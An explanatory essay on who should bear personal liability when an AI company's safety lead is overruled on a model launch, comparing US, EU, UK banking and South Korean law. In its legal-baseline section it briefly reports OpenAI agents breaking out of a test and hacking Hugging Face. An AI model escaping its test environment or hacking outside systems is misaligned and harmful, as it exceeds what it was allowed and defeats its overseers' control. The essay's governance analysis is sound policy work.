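# Accountability without authority for AI safety leads

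## What AI safety leads answer for and what they may decide

A safety lead is the person an AI company names to answer for the safety of its models. The title varies by company. OpenAI has a head of preparedness, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's framework for catastrophic risk. Safety leads and their staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they design safeguards against misuse. The decision to release a model usually belongs to someone more senior, most often the chief executive. If a release goes badly, the public, the employer or a court may therefore scapegoat a safety lead who argued against it, punishing them for a decision that someone else made.

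OpenAI advertised a post of this kind in December 2025. The advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, offered a base salary of $555,000 plus equity. The person hired would be the "directly responsible leader" for capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do), threat models (accounts of how those abilities could lead to harm) and mitigations. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the opening on X, writing "This will be a stressful job" and warning that the work would be difficult from the start (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*).

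The advertisement gives the head of preparedness broad duties but a narrow role in launches, which is to guide the interpretation of test results and make sure that they "directly inform launch decisions". Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides whether to launch. Some press coverage made the job sound more powerful. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) said the duties included determining when a model needs extra safeguards or limits on its deployment, a power the advertisement doesn't mention. Readers of that account could reasonably expect the head of preparedness to stop a bad launch.

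### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility is the duty to do the work. Accountability is the duty to explain how the work turned out to somebody who can judge the explanation and act on it, such as a board or a regulator. Liability is the legal consequence, and it is personal when a fine, ban, lawsuit or prosecution falls on an individual and not only on the company. All three can fall on different people in a large company, whereas in a one-person business they fall on the owner, who also makes the decisions.

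In an invented case, a safety lead's team finds, six days before a model's planned release, that a persistent user can get the model to give instructions for making a toxin. The safety lead reports this and recommends delaying the release by two weeks to fix it. A rival is about to launch, so the chief executive keeps the date. A month later somebody uses the flaw and people die.

The safety lead was responsible for the testing and did it properly, but the board still calls them in to explain because safety is in their job title. The state sues the company, which had published a promise to fix such flaws before release. So accountability has fallen on the safety lead and liability on the company, while the chief executive, who made the decision, has not yet had to explain anything.

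If the team had instead missed the flaw through carelessness, it would be fair to hold the safety lead to account, whoever approved the launch. The two cases look alike from outside the company, since both end with a dangerous model released to the public. Telling them apart requires a record of what the safety lead knew and recommended, and of who decided otherwise.

### A ladder of decision rights

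A decision right is a recognised power to advise on, escalate, delay, block or give final approval to a decision. The table applies each power to the invented launch.

| Decision right | What the safety lead can do in the week before launch | If the chief executive still wants Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Send the test results and a recommendation to whoever decides | The launch goes ahead, with or without a reply |
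| Escalate | Take the disagreement to the board or one of its committees | The launch goes ahead unless the board steps in by Tuesday |
| Delay | Hold the launch for a fixed period, say 14 days | The company launches when the period ends |
| Block | Refuse the launch for as long as the flaw remains | No launch, unless the rules allow an override |
| Finally approve | Sign the release or decline to sign it | No launch without the signature |

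The OpenAI advertisement describes the lowest rung. A power to stop begins at the third, with the right to delay.

The power to block a release and the power of final approval are almost the same until time runs short. A safety lead who can only block must act to stop a release, whereas a required signature holds the model back until the lead signs, even when the only problem is that the tests have not finished. A lead who signs has also vouched for the model, rather than merely not objecting to it, and will find it much harder to blame the chief executive afterwards. Some safety leads might therefore sensibly prefer the lesser power to block.

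California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on the most powerful AI models, requires large developers to run a channel through which safety staff can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. That could alert the board to a pattern of neglect, but it would be of little use when a decision is due within a week.

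Job descriptions can also leave the rung unclear. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI describe Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as overseeing compliance with the company's policy. That description is compatible with any row of the table. They suggest that Anthropic could require its board to sign off models above a certain level of capability. The directors would then hold the top rung, but the officer's rung would not change.

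An override weakens every level of authority below final approval, but does not necessarily make it worthless. If the chief executive can lift a safety lead's block by giving written reasons, the lead can no longer prevent the launch but gains a document showing who chose to launch. That document may matter almost as much as the block in deciding who is to blame.

### Fayol's principle

Today's management textbooks say that authority should match responsibility, meaning that nobody should have to answer for a result without the power to affect it. Management writers usually trace this rule to Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer who ran a large mining and metals company and published *Administration industrielle et générale* in 1916.

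Fayol argued mostly the other way, from authority to responsibility. He held that anyone who uses the right to give orders also takes on responsibility. He thought that people seek authority and fear responsibility, so a firm has to penalize the misuse of power. Under the textbook version, the safety lead is not to blame for a launch they could not prevent, while under Fayol's, the executive who ordered it is responsible.

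Fayol also saw why firms find this hard to carry out. It is easy to tell whether a workman did a task badly. With each step up the hierarchy, the work grows more complex and the result lies further from the original order, so it becomes harder to tell how much any one decision contributed. A model release involves many teams, and the harm may come months later through a stranger's actions, so even a company that fully accepted the principle would have trouble applying it.

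Companies routinely make managers answer for more than they control, which is a reasonable objection to the rule itself. A sales director answers for revenue although customers decide whether to buy, and that gap helps push a good director to find ways round obstacles. A chief executive could likewise expect a safety lead to win arguments. I do not think the comparison holds when the penalty is a ban or a criminal charge. A sales director who misses a target loses a bonus, but failing to persuade a superior who has the right to say no is a poor ground for a punishment that severe.

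### What a safety lead can lose

The penalties that a safety lead risks come from different hands, and they do not arrive together.

Legal standing is the kind that a state can take away, through fines, bans, civil judgments or convictions. The process is slow, and the authorities have to prove their case. Even an innocent defendant can spend years and a great deal of money on a defense.

OpenAI's advertisement described the post as "at-will", which in American law means that either side can end the employment at any time for any lawful reason. A company can also move a safety lead out of the role without dismissing them. SiliconANGLE reported that two people previously responsible for preparedness had moved to other work inside OpenAI, and although nothing in its account suggests punishment, it shows how easily this can happen.

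California's SB 53 gives some protection to any employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes a safety lead almost exactly. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. A warning to the chief executive can therefore be protected. If a dismissed employee shows that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

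The protection has a high threshold. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A safety lead who warns of smaller harms is protected only if the warning concerns a breach of SB 53 or qualifies under California's general whistleblower law. The statute protects only the warning, so the chief executive may still go ahead with the launch.

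A safety lead can lose their reputation without a court ruling or any standard of proof. Quartz's article about the OpenAI vacancy predicted that failures would leak into "why didn't anyone stop this?" meetings, and the person with "safety" in their title is the obvious one to ask. A safety lead who holds back a model that turns out to be harmless may also become known as an obstacle. The three losses don't always occur together. Resigning in protest may save a safety lead's reputation but means losing the job, while staying after being overruled keeps the salary but attaches their name to the result.

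### The legal baseline in December 2026

The main AI statutes place their safety duties on companies. None of them makes a safety lead personally liable for a launch.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty for the main safety duties | Individuals the company must name |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Three contacts for official inquiries |
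| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Points of contact |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, applies its heaviest duties to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model, and what internal governance ensures that the process is carried out. The company chooses which member of staff makes the decision.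 *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check it.

This affects decision rights indirectly, because a developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized. If the framework gives the safety lead a right to block decisions, a chief executive who ignores a block exposes the company to a lawsuit by the attorney general, but if the lead has only a right to advise, the company complies by listening to the advice. The law therefore strengthens whatever power the company has chosen to grant, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to grant less.

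Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's December 2025 RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it closely tracks California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under the amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must identify only three members of staff, as contacts, the first of whom receives inquiries from the authorities. A safety lead could be that first contact without becoming liable under the Act for the answers.

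One clause in the New York text preserves a developer's freedom to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm, and the Act's definition of "person" includes individuals. Developers would most likely use this argument against users who misuse a model, but the wording doesn't exclude employees. A company under pressure could publicly use the argument against its own safety lead, even where it would do little good in court.

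The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, comes closest to testing whether safety leads have real power. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it resembles the other two laws, except that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor has to assess how the company designates and empowers senior personnel. An auditor could therefore find that a safety lead had a title but no authority, though the consequences would still fall on the company.

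The EU AI Act likewise places its duties for the most capable general-purpose models on the "provider", whoever develops the model and puts it on the market. The European Commission can fine that provider. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, and companies that sign it commit to allocating responsibility for severe risks across their organisation. In finance, the UK's Senior Managers Regime goes further by tying named managers to written areas of responsibility.

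No regulator or prosecutor is publicly known to have fined or charged an AI safety lead over a launch. Leads already risk their jobs and reputations, but the legal risk still lies in the future. Even the laws that apply to companies have had little use so far. After OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act only on 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

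SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave obligations under other statutes intact, so a safety lead who lied to investigators or helped deceive investors would still face the same charges as any other employee.

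## The case for making the safety lead personally liable

The fullest argument for personal penalties comes from British banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks and taxpayers paid for the industry's failures, while the people who had run the banks rarely faced a penalty. Parliament responded by making a named manager responsible for each important duty. Advocates of personal liability for AI safety leads can borrow both the reasoning and the legal framework.

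### What Parliament found in the banks

Taxpayers' cash support for British banks peaked at £133 billion. In 2012 regulators also found that banks had rigged Libor, an interest rate that lenders around the world used to price loans, and Parliament appointed a commission of MPs and peers to examine the industry's standards. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that top bankers had dodged accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making".

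When a committee approves a product that later fails, each member can truthfully say that the decision was joint and that a colleague was responsible for the details. A regulator who wants to punish one of them has to show what that person did wrong. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called this obstacle an "accountability firewall". The Approved Persons Regime, then in force, gave little help because regulators vetted people for senior jobs without tying them to particular duties. Andrew Tyrie, the MP who chaired the Commission, called personal accountability "little more than an illusion in many parts of banking", according to *Sanctions and whistle-blower safety to change banking culture* (Pioneers Post, 2013).

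The Commission wanted every key responsibility in a bank to belong to one senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking the question to a committee. Regulators could then fine that person, restrict their duties or ban them from the industry, and a manager who behaved recklessly could go to prison. Once a regulator had won a case against the bank, the responsible manager would have to prove that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure.

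The members also thought that pay rewarded the wrong behaviour. Bank staff collected bonuses before the long-term results of their decisions appeared, and the penalties for failure were small or negligible. An AI company could have the same problem, since the revenue from an early launch arrives at once and any harm may take months to appear.

The Commission also found that the executives who best understood the risks sometimes had no route to the board or lacked the status to speak up. It therefore wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board and much greater protection for their independence. Those are the bank jobs most like a safety lead's, and the Commission tried to give the people in them more power as well as more accountability.

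CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) objected that boards usually take key decisions together, and that it was unfair to make managers prove their innocence when a regulator could not prove their guilt. The objection about proof was strong. Parliament enacted the reversed burden in 2013 but replaced it in 2016, before any regulator had used it. The objection about collective decisions is weaker, because the Commission wanted to change how banks make decisions. A manager who knows in advance that they are responsible for a risk has a reason to stop a committee from approving it without proper scrutiny. The main difficulty in applying this idea to safety leads is that they may not have the power to stop the committee.

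### How the Senior Managers Regime works

The Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in March 2016, and regulators extended it to insurers in 2018 and to most other financial firms in 2019. Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, designate certain posts as senior management functions. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a firm must have a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to one, and the regulator judges whether the candidate is fit and proper.

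The firm sends a statement of responsibilities with the application, setting out what the person will answer for. The regulators also prescribe some responsibilities that a firm has to allocate to somebody, so that an important duty isn't left without a manager responsible for it.

Each senior manager then owes a duty of responsibility, which Curvestone AI's *The Senior Managers Regime and AI* describes as taking "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the manager's own area. To enforce this duty, a regulator has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened, and that the manager failed to take steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

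The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the head of compliance hold separate functions, each with its own statement. The table lists them alongside the closest roles at AI companies.

| Function at a bank | What the holder mainly answers for | Nearest post at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Running the business, including the decision to take a risk | Chief executive |
| Chief risk officer | Identifying, measuring and reporting risks | OpenAI's head of preparedness |
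| Head of compliance | Checking that the firm follows the rules | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |

Under rules like these, the overruled safety lead in the invented launch would have a good answer for a regulator, and the chief executive would have to explain the decision. Anyone who cites the UK regime as a reason to make safety leads liable therefore has to accept that the chief executive would be liable too.

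Financial firms already apply these rules to the AI systems they use, and some of the difficulties would carry over to AI developers. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) explains that some firms have complained that managers should not have to answer for systems they do not fully understand, but the FCA thinks it reasonable to expect them to understand those systems. Lawyers at Addleshaw Goddard ask whether blame should fall on the manager who approved a tool or on a colleague elsewhere who understood the technology better.

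British regulators once consulted on whether to create a separate prescribed responsibility for AI, and the feedback was against it. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, compliance and risk leaders are becoming the named owners of AI anyway, often without a change of title.

The government is now cutting the regime's paperwork and aims to halve the administrative burden. It consulted between July and October 2025, received 58 responses and announced its plans in April 2026. The resulting bill entered the House of Lords on 19 May and was at committee stage in July 2026. It would let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Managers appointed this way would still have the same duties as other senior managers. The bill would also take statements of responsibilities out of statute and let the regulators decide when to require them,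 according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

The regulators' own first changes took effect in April and July 2026. Under the new guidance, firms may sometimes split a prescribed responsibility between managers, which lawyers at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026) welcome as closer to how businesses divide their work. Splitting responsibilities could also reopen a little of the gap that the Commission wanted to close. Some respondents to the government's consultation worried instead that if regulators cut too many senior functions, the remaining managers could carry a disproportionate share of responsibility.

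### The theory of the gatekeeper

In two articles published in 1984 and 1986, the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman explained why penalizing someone other than the wrongdoer might prevent harm. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct.

Auditors are the standard example of gatekeeper liability. A company that wants to sell shares using false accounts needs an auditor to sign them. If the fraud is worth £100 million to the company and the audit fee is £1 million, a penalty too small to deter the company can still make the auditor refuse. The company then can't sell the shares, and the state has prevented a fraud it might never have detected. The method works because the gatekeeper gains little from the wrongdoing and can withhold something the wrongdoer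 needs.

Kraakman set four conditions for this. Ordinary penalties on the wrongdoer must be failing, and the gatekeeper must lack strong enough reasons of their own to refuse. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. A refusal must reliably stop the misconduct, whatever the wrongdoer wants or the market offers as a substitute.

A safety lead meets some of these conditions well. Penalties on AI companies are small relative to their income. California's maximum penalty for a violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company becomes subject to the state's heaviest duties. The lead's team also runs the tests, so it will often learn of a danger before anyone else. But a company can release a model without the safety lead's signature unless its own policy requires one, whereas it can't sell shares to the public without audited accounts. The safety lead therefore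 lacks most of the power that makes it useful to hold auditors liable.

Safety leads are in an even weaker position because they are employees. An auditor who refuses one client keeps the others, but a safety lead has only one employer, who can replace them with someone more agreeable. Gilson (1990) asked whether lawyers would want to be gatekeepers and whether their clients would let them. Both questions apply even more strongly to an employee.

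### "I would lose my licence"

Supporters of liability can reply that the penalty gives the officer the power they otherwise lack. An officer with no formal right to block a launch can still tell the chief executive, "I would lose my licence if I let this through." This makes the refusal believable, because it is much harder to argue an officer out of protecting their own career than to dispute a risk estimate. The chief executive also has to consider that the regulator will notice if the officer resigns.

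Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI, comes close to this view in *Giorgos Tsetis: no one is personally accountable for AI* (2026). He argues that "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't on the list", so people who bear it make sure that problems reach them early. He says they will also slow down or say no when money is at stake, "because your name is attached to what happens next".

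Tsetis led the company, so the product stopped when he said no. Liability made someone who already had authority more careful, which does not show that it would give authority to a safety lead who has none. The same caution applies to the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' summary, the review treats the UK regime as a safeguard against firms that pursue "growth at all costs" and consider sanctions acceptable, but that regime also covers the chief executive.

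Licensing gives an officer some protection against dismissal, which a fine would not. Where a regulator must approve the successor, a firm that dismisses its chief risk officer has to explain the dismissal to the regulator and wait for approval. The deterrent is modest because firms can cover a short gap without approval, and it will weaken wherever regulators replace approval with notification. AI safety leads have no licence, so a law that only exposed them to fines would add personal risk without protecting them from dismissal.

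### When a penalty makes someone object

A small model helps test the leverage claim. Let *a* be the chance that the safety lead's objection stops a launch, and *p* the chance that the launch causes harm if it goes ahead. *L* is the penalty the lead faces if harm occurs. *c* is what the lead loses by objecting, through lost goodwill or a missed promotion, whether or not the objection works.

A lead who stays silent expects to lose *p* × *L*. A lead who objects pays *c* for certain and still faces the penalty whenever the objection fails, so expects to lose (1 − *a*) × *p* × *L* + *c*. Objecting is therefore the better choice when

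*a* × *p* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the penalty the lead can expect to avoid by objecting. The table uses invented figures, with *p* at 10% and *c* at 5.

| Chance that an objection succeeds (*a*) | Penalty (*L*) | Penalty avoided by objecting | What the lead does | Chance of harm | Lead's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 8 | Objects | 2% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 2 | Stays silent | 10% | 10 |
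| 0.2 | 300 | 6 | Objects | 8% | 29 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 24 | Objects | 2% | 11 |

At the original penalty, a lead whose objections usually succeed will object, because objecting reduces the expected penalty by 8, more than the 5 the lead loses by objecting. A lead whose objections usually fail stays silent, because objecting would reduce the expected penalty by only 2. Tripling the penalty raises that reduction to 6, so the second lead objects too, but four in five of those objections still fail. The chance of harm falls only from 10% to 8%, and the lead faces an expected penalty of 24 on top of the 5 lost by objecting. Raising *a*, the chance that an objection succeeds, to 0.8 at the original penalty would have cut the chance of harm to 2% and left the lead better off.

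Candidates can make this calculation before they accept the job. Suppose the company offers extra pay worth 10 per launch to cover the risk. With *a* at 0.2 and the penalty at 300, a candidate who puts the danger at 10% expects to lose 29 and declines. A candidate who puts it at 1% expects to lose 3 by staying silent, and accepts. The job would therefore go to someone who sees little danger, even though lawmakers raised the penalty to make safety leads more cautious.

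High penalties also make objections less informative. The lead objects whenever *p* exceeds *c* ÷ (*a* × *L*). If *a* is 0.8, the threshold is 6.25% for a penalty of 100, about 2% for 300 and about 0.6% for 1,000. A chief executive who hears an objection to almost every launch will start to discount the objections, and *a* will fall.

The model is harsher than British law in one respect. In the model, a lead who objected and was overruled pays as much as one who kept quiet, whereas the UK duty requires only reasonable steps. Adding a defence for recorded objections would change the model's calculations. *L* counts only what the lead personally pays, so the penalty loses most of its effect if the company reimburses the fine. The FCA forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff.

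Many safety leads would also care about the harm itself, which has the same effect as a larger penalty. Someone who would feel a disaster as a loss of 300 objects at *a* = 0.2 even without a legal penalty, so liability mainly gives them a reason to leave.

Liability therefore works through authority and can't replace it. When *a* is zero, no penalty makes objecting worthwhile. The leverage claim holds only if liability raises *a*. At a penalty of 100, liability would have to raise *a* from 0.2 to above 0.5 before the weak lead objected.

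### Evidence that would settle the leverage claim

The best evidence would be a record of objections and their outcomes. For officers whose formal powers did not change, a researcher could compare the share of objections that altered a decision before and after personal liability began. The staged start of the Senior Managers Regime makes this possible in principle. Banks came under it in 2016 and most investment firms only in 2019, so the later group could serve as a comparison. If risk officers began to succeed with more of their objections at the banks but not at the investment firms, that would support the leverage claim.

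However, chief executives became liable on the same day as their risk officers, and a chief executive with a career to lose may listen more carefully. A clean test needs firms where only the officer's liability changed. Counting objections would not be enough either, because a higher penalty produces more of them even when almost all fail. If vacancies took longer to fill, pay rose and tenures shortened while the success rate of objections stayed flat, that would suggest the regime had raised *L* without changing *a*.

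Companies rarely publish the necessary figures. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks AI companies to report how many decisions were challenged and how many changed as a result. It treats the number of changed decisions as the most informative measure of control, and that number is close to a direct count of successful objections.

### Proposals for AI companies

Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 would extend personal accountability to the AI industry, mostly for people senior to the safety lead. Tsetis wants consequences for leaders who knowingly release seriously risky systems, underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. Under his proposal, a safety lead whose warning was ignored would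 more likely be a witness than a defendant.

The economist Dean Baker goes further in *On the Money* (2026), arguing that AI companies and their managers should face massive fines, prosecution and jail if they let their models run wild. He thinks existing laws would be enough if prosecutors were willing to use them, though he does not expect the current US Justice Department to do so. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

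Britain invented the named-manager rules but has no frontier AI safety law to attach them to. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's framework, including inadequate liability and the lack of powers to halt a deployment. A proposal to penalize individual managers would probably meet resistance. When MPs tried in January 2023 to widen managers' criminal liability under the Online Safety Bill, the trade body techUK objected that managers could face prosecution despite their best efforts. It also warned that they would have less reason to be based in the UK, which is the model's recruitment problem on a national scale.

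Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to the UK regime. They want a named person to own every consequential decision at an AI company, including the earlier choices that make a release hard to stop. Before acting on a decision, the company would record it, along with the evidence, any challenge and the response. An executive who overrode a warning would be named in the record, while an outside supervisor would keep the challenger's name confidential. A company could begin by publishing such records voluntarily, with contracts and then legislation to follow. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea.

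In their scheme, the person named as accountable is whoever approves the launch, usually the chief executive. They would judge the process instead of the outcome, so that person could use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. They also warn that people who face too much personal liability choose whatever is easiest to defend, as a surgeon might keep their death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. For a safety lead, the easiest course to defend would be to object to every launch.

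## The case for holding those who can overrule the safety lead liable

A safety lead who objects to every launch to protect themselves is little help to a chief executive who needs to know which launches are dangerous. The opposing view is that the penalty should fall on whoever makes the decision, whether that is the chief executive who approves a release, the directors who could have stopped it, or the company that profits from it. The safety lead would then have less reason to distort their advice.

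The model of objections supports this view up to a point, because a chief executive with the final say can always stop the launch, so *a*, the chance of success, is 1. But a chief executive also loses more by waiting. Suppose a safety lead loses 5 from a delay, and a chief executive loses 50 in bonus and standing with investors. With a 10% chance of harm, a safety lead who had the final say would wait if the penalty exceeded 50, while the chief executive would wait only if it exceeded 500. Penalties for chief executives therefore have to be much heavier, and laws in the United States and South Korea that target senior decision-makers allow prison terms.

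### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

American food and drug law has followed this approach for more than eighty years. Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some shipments were adulterated or mislabelled, and prosecutors charged both Dotterweich and the company. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew about the bad shipments. The majority reasoned that customers could not protect themselves, so the law could place the risk on a person in a responsible position. It left prosecutors and juries to decide which employees held such a position.

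*United States v. Park* (1975) clarified the test. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him, and found rodents again when they returned some weeks later. Park said he had passed the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. If an officer produced evidence that he had been "powerless" to prevent the violation, prosecutors had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

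The overruled safety lead in the hypothetical launch would have a strong defence under this test, because they asked for a delay and had no right to impose one. The chief executive could not claim to have been powerless, because they could have held the model back with a single instruction. A safety lead who had the right to go to the board and did not use it would have a weaker defence.

The penalties can be much heavier than Park's. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison terms for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg business linked to a salmonella outbreak, although neither admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated. Wilfred Chow, a former bank lawyer writing for Reuters Events, says the Park standard is essentially strict liability and its test of authority is somewhat vague. He doubts that punishing executives who had no effective control over a violation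 makes anyone more vigilant. The doctrine has spread to some environmental laws, but the main American AI statutes contain nothing like it.

### Compliance officers as advisers

US financial regulators face a similar question about chief compliance officers, who oversee whether a firm follows the law and its own rules. The New York City Bar Association's *Report on Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* argues that fear of personal liability makes these officers less effective. Regulators judge with hindsight what an officer should have noticed, but the officer had to decide at the time with little guidance. Some officers respond by avoiding useful work or keeping their distance from the business, and others leave the profession. The association also pointed to numerous cases in which the compliance officer was the only officer regulators held to account.

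The association accepted that officers who join in misconduct or obstruct investigators deserve punishment, but its complaint was about officers who had merely done the job badly. In 2015 the enforcement director of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) spoke of charging officers for a "wholesale failure" to carry out their duties. Three years later the SEC wrote of officers who fail "meaningfully" to implement compliance programmes, which could cover many more people. An officer deciding whether to take a job could not tell which standard would apply.

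Some evidence suggests that liability drives good people out. Pacella (2019), in *Compliance Officers*, cites a report that three times as many senior bank compliance executives left their jobs in 2015 as in 2014, and a survey in which 60% of compliance chiefs at public companies said they would think more carefully about future roles. But banks were competing hard for compliance staff in those years, so some of those who left may have done so for better pay. The figures also don't show whether the best officers were the ones leaving.

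The SEC already leaned towards holding the person in charge responsible. Pacella explains that, in the SEC's view, a compliance officer does not become a supervisor merely by holding the title. The chief executive of a brokerage firm is responsible for compliance until they reasonably delegate it, and must still check that the delegate is doing the work.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms, set out a similar approach in Regulatory Notice 22-10 (2022). Its supervision rule applies to a chief compliance officer only if the firm has given that person supervisory duties. The firm might do this in its written procedures, or its president might informally ask the officer to supervise particular staff. FINRA then considers whether the officer carried out those duties reasonably. Ignoring several clear warnings counts against the officer, while a lack of staff or budget,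 or a poorly defined role, counts in their favour.

At an AI company, this would protect a safety lead who only advises, but not one whom the chief executive had casually told to "handle" a launch, because that instruction could pass on the duty without the resources to perform it. FINRA considers staff and budget, which reduces the unfairness, but the officer must still argue that these were inadequate after an investigation has begun.

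### South Korea's chief safety officers

South Korea has tested whether a company can move liability from its chief executive to a safety officer. The Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022 for companies with at least 50 workers, and two years later for most smaller ones. A "responsible managing officer" who neglects duties under the Act, such as setting up and funding a safety system, faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000) if a worker dies as a result. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act*, a company owes these duties to contractors' workers only where it actually controls the workplace.

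The difficulty lay in the word "or" in the definition, which the law firm Shin & Kim translates as the person who represents and oversees the business "or a person who similarly manages safety and health affairs". If "or" let a company choose between the two, it could protect its chief executive by appointing a chief safety officer.

Many companies made such appointments. After a year, the Korean chamber of commerce warned its members that investigators saw appointing a safety officer as an attempt to shield the chief executive, according to Asia Economy's *KCCI Proposes Step-by-Step Response Measures for Major Industrial Accidents*. Prosecutors said they would charge whoever had the real power to decide on safety. The labour ministry concentrated on chief executives, and critics complained that this undermined the new safety officers (Choi and Heo, in *Prosecution's Consecutive CEO Indictments...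 Focus on Unconstitutionality Ruling*).

Judges at first refused to accept a safety officer in place of the chief executive as the responsible manager. *중대재해처벌법상 ‘경영책임자등’의 범위에 관한 판례 분석* (2026), a study of all 53 lower-court rulings up to July 2025, found none that treated a safety officer alone as that manager. The courts chose the chief executive because that person made the final decisions and had the power to direct others. Being the responsible manager does not by itself make someone guilty, according to the study.

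A branch court in Yeoju broke the pattern on 19 December 2025 by acquitting a main contractor's chief executive in a case over the death of a subcontractor's worker. The worker died on a warehouse site in March 2023 when his head was trapped between a steel structure and the guard rail of a lifting platform. Prosecutors charged the chief executive with failing to make two checks required every six months, one on the site's safety supervisor and one on how the company chose its subcontractors. The court's reason for acquitting was that the chief safety officer had the final power to approve both matters.

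According to Shin & Kim's 2026 note on the acquittal, the judges relied on four facts:

- The company had created a separate safety office in 2022, moved all safety work into it and made its head the chief safety officer.
- The safety officer had 30 years of experience in construction, while the chief executive had little.
- The safety officer sat on the board and was an executive, not just a member of staff who handled safety.
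- The safety officer had actually used the power of final approval.

The court added that a chief executive who had personally made the final decision on the matter that led to an accident could still be guilty. Shin & Kim expected prosecutors to appeal.

Three of these facts concern status and power, but comparing experience raises a problem. Most chief executives of AI companies know less about dangerous-capability testing than their safety leads do. Letting inexperience help a chief executive escape liability would reward those who stayed ignorant of the risks their companies were taking.

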